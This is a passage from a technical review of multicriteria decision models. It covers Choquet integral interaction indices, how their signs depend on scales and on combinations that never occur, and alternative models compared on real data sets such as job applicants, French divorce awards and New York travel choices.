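Whether the answers determine the sign of an interaction also depends on which options they compare. Suppose the dean prefers a student with 4 in every subject to one with 20 in mathematics and 0 elsewhere, and also to one with 20 in statistics and 0 elsewhere. Then mathematics and statistics each weigh less than 0.2. If the dean also prefers a student with 20 in both and 0 in language to one with 8 in every subject, the two together weigh more than 0.4. In a 2-additive model, these three answers make mathematics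 and statistics necessarily complementary. The five answers about hospitals determined no sign, although they concerned just as few criteria at a time.

Asking decision makers how strongly they prefer one option to another would narrow the set of capacities further. Labreuche suggested this to Mayag and Bouyssou, believing that many decision makers are comfortable making such judgments about familiar options.

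Some analysts instead ask people which criteria interact and impose the stated signs as constraints, as in the study of housing projects in Turin. Mayag and Bouyssou doubt that this works as intended. The dean reasons that mathematics and statistics overlap, but the resulting preferences are compatible with a positive interaction index. The sign of an index may therefore not match what people mean by redundancy. If an analyst imposes a sign, finding it in the fitted model is not independent evidence for it.

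### Options that never occur

The reply depends on the person being able to judge every combination of scores, but in practice some combinations may be impossible. Bouyssou and colleagues describe a surveillance system that reports intruders, and evaluate its reports on three criteria: the intruder's identity, rough location and fine location. A report that places the intruder in the wrong zone cannot have the exact position right, so the score for fine location never exceeds the score for rough location.

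Suppose the value of every report that can occur is the plain average of its three scores. This determines all the weights except those of the two groups that contain fine location but not rough location. No real report involves these weights, but the interaction index for rough and fine location depends on them:

| Weight of fine location | Weight of identity and fine location | Interaction, rough and fine location |
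|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| 1/3 | 2/3 | 0 |
| 2/3 | 1 | −1/3 |

Each real report gets the same value under all three capacities, so no amount of data about real reports could determine the sign. A fitting method will still return a sign, but which one depends on the method's penalty, default capacity or starting point.

Bouyssou and colleagues propose computing the indices only from the groups that can contribute to the value of a real option. For identity and rough location, the average over groups then reduces to μ({identity, rough}) − μ({identity}) − μ({rough}). For rough and fine location, no such index exists, because one can never observe fine location without rough location.

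The ordinary index gives rare combinations as much influence as common ones, so sparse data about unusual options may determine its sign.

### Interactions that come from the scales

Mayag and Bouyssou assume that the scales are known and commensurate. An interaction that is necessary with one set of scales may disappear with another.

Suppose three countries score (0.6, 0.6), (0.9, 0.4) and (0.4, 0.9) on two criteria. The geometric mean ranks them equally because the product of the scores is 0.36 each time. For a Choquet integral fitted to the raw scores to rank them equally, the weight μ of each criterion must satisfy 0.4 + 0.5μ = 0.6. Each weight is therefore 0.4, which requires a positive interaction of 0.2. With logarithmic scales, the same ranking requires equal weights and no interaction.

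Changing the scales cannot remove all interaction from the dean's preferences, because no scales make them additive. But the scales can determine which subjects seem to interact. With the earlier remedy for students E to H, which scored a 14 in mathematics as 16, the dean's preferences required 2μ(MS) − μ(M) < 1 and μ(MS) + μ(S) > 1. Together these give μ(M) + μ(S) > μ(MS), so in a 2-additive model mathematics and statistics are necessarily substitutes, which agrees with the dean's own reasoning.

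Another remedy is to leave the 14 alone and score a 9 in mathematics as 6.5. Mathematics is then the worst subject of G and H, and the function 0.25 S + 0.75 min(M, L) gives E, F, G and H values of 9.25, 9.75, 8.88 and 8.63, as the dean's preferences require. In this function, mathematics and statistics do not interact. With these scores, the preferences require μ(MS) + μ(S) < 1 and μ(SL) < 2μ(S). In a 2-additive capacity, the interaction between mathematics and language equals

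1 − μ(MS) − μ(SL) + μ(S),

which is greater than 1 − μ(MS) − μ(S) and so must be positive. Now mathematics and language are necessarily complements.

Each conclusion holds for every 2-additive capacity that fits, but only under its own scale for mathematics. To choose between them, an analyst would have to ask the dean whether a 14 in mathematics is better than a 15 in statistics, and whether a 9 in mathematics is worse than a 7 in language.

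## Other utility functions with interaction, and how they compare on human judgements

The Choquet integral sorts a student's marks, so it compares marks in different subjects. This is why the signs of the dean's interactions depended on the scale for mathematics. Several other utility functions allow interaction without comparing criteria in this way, and some can represent preferences that no Choquet integral can.

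### Products instead of minima

The multilinear model also uses a capacity, but it multiplies the scores in a group instead of taking the lowest:

U(x) = Σ_{S⊆N} m(S) × Π_{i∈S} z_i,

where all scores lie between 0 and 1. One can read each score as the probability that the option turns out satisfactory on that criterion, independently of the others. U is then the expected weight of the criteria on which it turns out satisfactory. Herin traces the formula to game theory and its use for decisions to Keeney and Raiffa in 1976.

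Take again two criteria that weigh 0.3 each alone and 1 together, so that the masses are 0.3, 0.3 and 0.4. The two models then value two options as follows:

| Scores | Choquet integral | Multilinear model |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 and 0.8 | 0.06 + 0.24 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.38 | 0.06 + 0.24 + 0.4 × 0.16 = 0.364 |
| 0.4 and 0.4 | 0.12 + 0.12 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.40 | 0.12 + 0.12 + 0.4 × 0.16 = 0.304 |

The models always give the same value to a binary option, but they rank these two options differently. Each option's scores multiply to 0.16, so the multilinear model gives both options the same bonus and ranks the one with the higher total first. It also gives the balanced option a value below both of its scores, which a Choquet integral never does.

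In the multilinear model, the effect of one score changes gradually as another rises, and not only when one score passes another. This suits the dean's rule, which depends on the mathematics mark itself. With the marks divided by 20, the function

U = 0.375 × statistics + 0.625 × mathematics × language

makes an extra mark in language worth more than one in statistics exactly when the mathematics mark is above 12. It therefore reproduces all four of the dean's preferences (B over A, C over D, F over E and G over H), which no Choquet integral can do with the marks as scores. Nor does the multilinear model need commensurate scales. Changing the zero or the unit of one scale changes the masses, but the function remains multilinear.

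In both models, there may be no capacity that ranks an option first, even if no other option beats it on every criterion. Herin notes that the weighted Chebyshev norm avoids this problem. It scores an option by its largest weighted shortfall from an ideal option with the highest available score on every criterion. But this norm cannot represent every ranking. Suppose a person prefers (1, 0.5, 1) to (0.5, 1, 1) but (0.5, 1, 0) to (1, 0.5, 0). Under the norm, the first preference requires criterion 1 to weigh more than criterion 2, which rules out the second preference. The Choquet integral 0.4z_2 + 0.6 min(z_1, z_3) reproduces both.

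### Separate capacities for gains and losses

People may combine good scores differently from bad ones. The bipolar Choquet integral allows for this with two capacities, μ for gains and ν for losses. It treats a score of 0 as neutral, higher scores as good and lower scores as bad. An option's gains are its scores with the negative ones set to 0, and its losses are its scores with the positive ones set to 0. The option's value is the Choquet integral of its gains under μ plus that of its losses under ν. If the two capacities are the same, this equals the ordinary Choquet integral. Herin describes the model as inspired by Kahneman and Tversky's prospect theory, in which people weigh gains and losses differently.

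For example, an option might score 0.6 on criterion 1 and −0.4 on criterion 2, with each criterion having a weight of 0.3 under μ. The gain is worth 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.18. The loss is worth −0.4 × (1 − ν({1})), because the weight of a loss on criterion 2 alone is the full weight of 1 minus the weight of criterion 1 under ν. If ν({1}) is 0.3, the loss is worth −0.28 and the option is worse than neutral, at −0.10. If ν({1}) is 0.7, the loss is worth −0.12 and the option is worth 0.06.

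The second capacity doubles the number of weights, to 2,044 for ten criteria. If all subjects have the same neutral mark, it does not resolve the earlier contradiction between the comonotone students E to H, because F and G together have the same gains and losses in each subject as E and H together.

### Ordered levels and sufficient groups

The Sugeno integral needs no numbers at all. With the scores in increasing order and A_(k) again the criteria in positions k to n, it is

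U(x) = max_k min(z_(k), μ(A_(k))).

Suppose scores and weights can be poor, fair, good or excellent. A hotel has an excellent location and fair comfort. Location alone has the weight "good", and the two criteria together have the weight "excellent". The lower of "fair" and "excellent" is fair, and the lower of "excellent" and "good" is good. The hotel's overall score is the higher of these two results, which is good. Improving its comfort from fair to good would not change the overall score.

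The Sugeno integral also needs commensurate levels, because the scores and weights must share one ordered scale. With the marks as scores, it cannot represent even the dean's first two preferences. B beats A only if mathematics and statistics together weigh less than 9, but C beats D only if statistics alone weighs more than 11.

Abbaszadeh and Hüllermeier use the Sugeno integral to accept options whose value reaches a threshold β. They show that an option passes exactly when some group of criteria has a weight of at least β and the option scores at least β on every criterion in that group. The model is therefore equivalent to a list of rules such as "accept if location and price are both satisfactory". It is still very flexible, since its VC dimension for n criteria grows at least as fast as 2^n/√n, like the Choquet integral's.

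Non-compensatory sorting uses such rules directly. Each criterion has a required level, and an option belongs to the good category if it reaches the required level on every criterion in at least one sufficient group of criteria. Levels on different criteria need not be commensurate, because the rule compares each level only with the one required on the same criterion. In a simpler version, MR-Sort, a group is sufficient if the weights of its criteria add up to at least some threshold.

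MR-Sort cannot represent a person who accepts a flat if it is satisfactory on rent and size, or on location and quiet, but rejects it if it is satisfactory only on some other pair. To accept the first two pairs, the four weights must add up to at least twice the threshold, but to reject both rent with location and size with quiet, they must add up to less than twice the threshold. A 2-additive capacity with a mass of 0.5 on each acceptable pair and a threshold of 0.5 reproduces the person's judgements.

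*Elicitation of the parameters of a multi-criteria sorting model* (Ersek Uyanık, 2023) develops ways to find the sufficient groups by questioning the person. The person says whether an option that meets the requirements only on a given group of criteria belongs to the good category. If it does, every group containing this one is also sufficient, and if not, every group within it is also insufficient. An algorithm by Hansel needs at most C(n, ⌊n/2⌋) + C(n, ⌊n/2⌋ + 1) answers, which is 10 for four criteria, 35 for six and 462 for ten. No method can guarantee fewer. Ersek Uyanık's preferred algorithm doesn't have this guarantee, but it can use what the person says about the relative importance of the criteria. The thesis names the number and difficulty of the questions as the main obstacle in practice.

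### Adding functions of several criteria

Generalised additive utility drops the capacity altogether. It has the form

U(x) = Σ_S u_S(x_S),

where S runs over a chosen family of groups and u_S can be any function of the levels on the criteria in S. Since it doesn't compare levels on different criteria, it needs no commensurate scales.

It can even represent people whose preference between two levels of one criterion depends on another criterion. In an example by Herin, someone choosing a holiday home prefers a pool to a sauna if the home is by the sea, but a sauna to a pool if it is in the mountains. A function of location and leisure facility can give the pool 1 and the sauna 0.5 by the sea, and the reverse in the mountains. A model cannot represent these preferences if it first gives each facility a fixed score and its overall value never falls when a score rises.

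This freedom requires many parameters. If ten criteria have five levels each, the functions for all 45 pairs have 1,125 entries, whereas a 2-additive capacity needs 45 masses, one per pair. Different sets of functions can also give the same utility. For example, (x_1 − x_2)² + 2x_1(x_2 + x_3) seems to contain an interaction between the first two criteria, but it equals x_1² + x_2² + 2x_1x_3, where only criteria 1 and 3 interact. To avoid this ambiguity, Herin requires each function to average zero over each of its criteria, or to be zero whenever one of its criteria is at a fixed reference level.

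Liu, Kadziński and colleagues (2019) use a more restricted model in *Data-driven preference learning methods for value-driven multiple criteria sorting with interacting criteria*. It adds bonuses and penalties for pairs of criteria to an additive value function. They suggest a bonus for computers that are both fast and cheap, because fast computers are usually expensive, and a penalty for computers with a fast processor and many cores, because these features often come together. However, both reasons concern which combinations of features are common, and a buyer may value two features independently even if they usually occur together.

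The model divides the range of each criterion into a few equal intervals. With two intervals, a mark of 14 out of 20 covers all of the first and 40% of the second. The bonus or penalty for a pair of intervals from two different criteria is a coefficient times the product of the fractions of those intervals that the option covers. The multilinear function for the dean is a model of this kind with one interval per subject. Another version uses the smaller fraction instead of the product, so it again depends on comparing positions on different criteria.

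Liu and colleagues let each criterion interact with at most one other, so that few conditions are needed to keep the function monotone. Their model therefore cannot include both interactions in their own example, because both involve processor speed. Choosing the pairs also slows fitting, which took about 1,000 seconds with eight criteria, compared with 20 seconds for the model without interaction.

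### Sorting nine data sets

Liu and colleagues compared their model with three others on nine data sets, repeating the cross-validation 100 times. UTADIS is an older method for fitting an additive value function to sorted options. The second additive model has the same form, but Liu and colleagues fit it in the same way as the model with bonuses and penalties. These are the error rates in percent:

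| Data | Options | UTADIS | Additive | Choquet | Bonuses and penalties |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychologists on applicants | 488 | 13.9 | 13.6 | 10.6 | 9.6 |
| Students on lecturers | 1,000 | 17.0 | 10.4 | 9.9 | 8.3 |
| Accepting applicants | 1,000 | 18.9 | 15.0 | 16.6 | 11.7 |
| Car evaluation | 1,728 | 10.9 | 7.6 | 7.8 | 5.8 |
| House prices | 120 | 17.5 | 16.4 | 14.7 | 12.5 |
| Processor speed | 209 | 7.5 | 8.0 | 7.3 | 6.1 |
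| Breast cancer | 278 | 28.9 | 25.3 | 27.1 | 24.5 |
| Fuel consumption of cars | 392 | 15.7 | 11.4 | 11.6 | 10.6 |
| Mammograms | 830 | 17.2 | 14.2 | 13.7 | 12.5 |

The most informative comparison is between the last column and the second additive model, because both learn their scales in the same way. Allowing interaction lowers the error by 0.8 to 4 percentage points, and by 2.1 to 4 points for the first three data sets, which record people's judgements. But Liu and colleagues report only the most accurate variant of each of their two models, and the model with interaction has more variants, so it has more chances to do well by luck.

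How one fits an additive function matters about as much as interaction does. On six of the nine data sets, switching from UTADIS to the second additive model reduces the error more than adding interaction does. This additive model also beats the Choquet integral on four data sets, including the one on accepting applicants. Liu and colleagues attribute the Choquet integral's weaker results to its scores, which they computed in advance, assuming that all criteria have scales of the same shape.

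The same paper analyses the Polish science ministry's classification of 993 research units into four classes, based on four criteria. For the 282 units in the humanities and social sciences, the additive model classified 95.6% correctly. The version with products classified 96.0% correctly and the one with minima 95.9%. The two versions found different interactions:

| Version | Scientific activity | Scientific potential |
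|---|---|---|
| Products | penalty with material effects | penalty with other effects |
| Minima | bonus with other effects | penalty with material effects |

We can't infer much from either result about how the ministry judges research, because the two versions predict almost equally well and an additive function predicts nearly as well without any interaction.

### When flexible scales are enough

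In Herin's thesis, an additive model with flexible scales had a lower average error than a 2-additive Choquet integral on all six real data sets. The Choquet integral used levels that Herin had rescaled to run from 0 to 1, while the additive model learned a curve for each criterion. Herin also fitted two generalised additive models. One had functions of single criteria and pairs, while the other could use groups of any size, with a penalty to keep their number small. Each model trained on 80% of the options. These are the mean absolute errors:

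| Data | Options | Linear | 2-additive Choquet | Additive, flexible scales | With pairs | With any groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychologists on applicants | 488 | 0.082 | 0.085 | 0.083 | 0.084 | 0.084 |
| Students on lecturers | 1,000 | 0.235 | 0.254 | 0.232 | 0.171 | 0.124 |
| Accepting applicants | 1,000 | 0.243 | 0.243 | 0.201 | 0.118 | 0.047 |
| Quality of life in cities | 216 | 0.063 | 0.067 | 0.049 | 0.051 | 0.051 |
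| Processor speed | 209 | 0.028 | 0.018 | 0.009 | 0.008 | 0.008 |
| Fuel consumption of cars | 392 | 0.064 | 0.101 | 0.056 | 0.054 | 0.052 |

For four of the data sets, interaction adds little or nothing once the scales are flexible. For the processors, the Choquet integral clearly beats the linear model, but the flexible additive model beats both. Someone who compared only the Choquet integral and the linear model might conclude that the criteria interact, although curved scales explain the data better.

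By contrast, allowing any group of criteria to interact cuts the error by about half for the lecturers and by three quarters for the decisions about applicants. Herin concludes that more than two criteria interact. However, both data sets have only four criteria, so a function of all four can come close to storing a separate value for each combination of levels. The function also need not be monotone, so some of the improvement may come from patterns that no capacity could represent. In a second set of tests with a different kind of curve, adding pairs reduced the error for the lecturers only from 0.226 to 0.212, and most of the gain came from larger groups.

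### Divorce settlements

Herin also worked with legal scholars to predict the lump sums or annuities that French judges award to the financially weaker spouse after a divorce. The law lists factors such as the length of the marriage and the spouses' health but gives no formula. The data cover 647 cases from 2013 in which the spouses disagreed about the amount and the judge awarded the wife a payment. Each case has 25 variables, including the amounts requested and offered.

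With 25 variables, a general capacity would have more than 33 million masses, so Herin allowed only groups of up to three and penalised the masses. The other models are linear. Two of them use a loss that ignores small errors and counts larger ones in proportion to their size, as the Choquet model does. The table gives the median error as a percentage of the actual award, averaged over five test sets:

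| Model | All cases | Awards above €20,000 | Awards below €20,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, least squares | 39.0 | 29.2 | 30.1 |
| Linear, new loss | 34.6 | 26.4 | 32.6 |
| Linear, new loss and penalty | 33.3 | 23.3 | 32.6 |
| Choquet, new loss and penalty | 31.8 | 23.3 | 27.2 |

The Choquet model improves on least squares by 7.2 points, of which 5.7 come from the loss function and the penalty. Interaction contributes the other 1.5 points, less than the variation between test sets. For the larger awards, interaction did not help, and the method selected a linear model with just two variables, the amounts requested and offered.

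For the smaller awards, the Choquet model has a clear advantage and uses only ten variables. This result is hard to use, because nobody knows before the ruling which half a case belongs to. Splitting the cases by award size also reveals part of the answer, which may be why every model does better on each half than on all the cases together. Herin did not test an additive model with flexible scales, so nonlinear effects of single variables might explain some of the Choquet model's advantage.

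### Travel choices in New York

*A Multinomial Probit Model with Choquet Integral and Attribute Cut-offs* analyses choices by 1,507 New Yorkers. Each chose seven times between their usual transport, a private Uber and a shared one. Travel time, waiting and walking time, and cost enter the Choquet integral, and other features enter a weighted sum. The last column shows the geometric mean of the probabilities each model gives to the choices people made, which would be 33.3% for a model that gave all three options equal probability.

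| Utility function | Parameters | Log-likelihood | Mean probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | 11 | −8,995.9 | 42.6% |
| Weighted sum with interactions | 15 | −8,812.6 | 43.4% |
| Choquet integral | 15 | −8,736.4 | 43.7% |
| Choquet integral with cut-offs | 57 | −8,511.7 | 44.6% |

The cut-offs are levels beyond which a further change in time or cost makes no difference. In the last model, they vary with the traveller's characteristics and the means of transport. Interaction barely changes the predicted probabilities, but with more than 10,000 choices, the improvement in fit is far too large to be due to chance. The paper reports fit only on the choices used to estimate the models.

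The Choquet models also rescale each trip's time and cost relative to the other trips on offer, which could explain part of their advantage over the weighted sums. Adding cut-offs to a weighted sum would have shown how much flexible scales help without interaction, but numerical problems prevented the estimation. The cut-offs also change the interaction indices. The index for travel time and waiting time is 0.18 without cut-offs, −0.03 with the same cut-offs for everyone, and 0.09 with cut-offs that depend on the traveller and the means of transport. Only the index for waiting time and cost is positive in every version.

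### Evidence about individual people

The divorce and travel data pool many people's decisions, which can create an interaction that is absent from each person's own decisions. Suppose one judge handles long marriages and takes the wife's age into account, while another handles short ones and ignores it. Each judge may use a weighted sum, but in the pooled data the wife's age matters only if the marriage was long.

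Two of the data sets allow conclusions about individuals: the film ratings of 50 users, and the 1,000 judgements of job applicants, which Herin describes as coming from one decision maker. On the film ratings, much of the advantage of Gilbert and colleagues' model with interaction came from making no prediction about ties.

Results for this decision maker differ on whether allowing interaction helps. It made almost no difference in the experiments with choquistic regression. Liu and colleagues report a clear benefit, although they sorted the applicants into three classes instead of two. The benefit was even larger with Herin's generalised additive model. The studies used different targets and measures of error, so their figures are not directly comparable. The results are consistent in showing little advantage from the Choquet integral with fixed scales for this decision maker. It was no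 better than a linear model in Herin's tests, and an additive model with flexible scales beat it in the comparisons by Herin and by Liu and colleagues.
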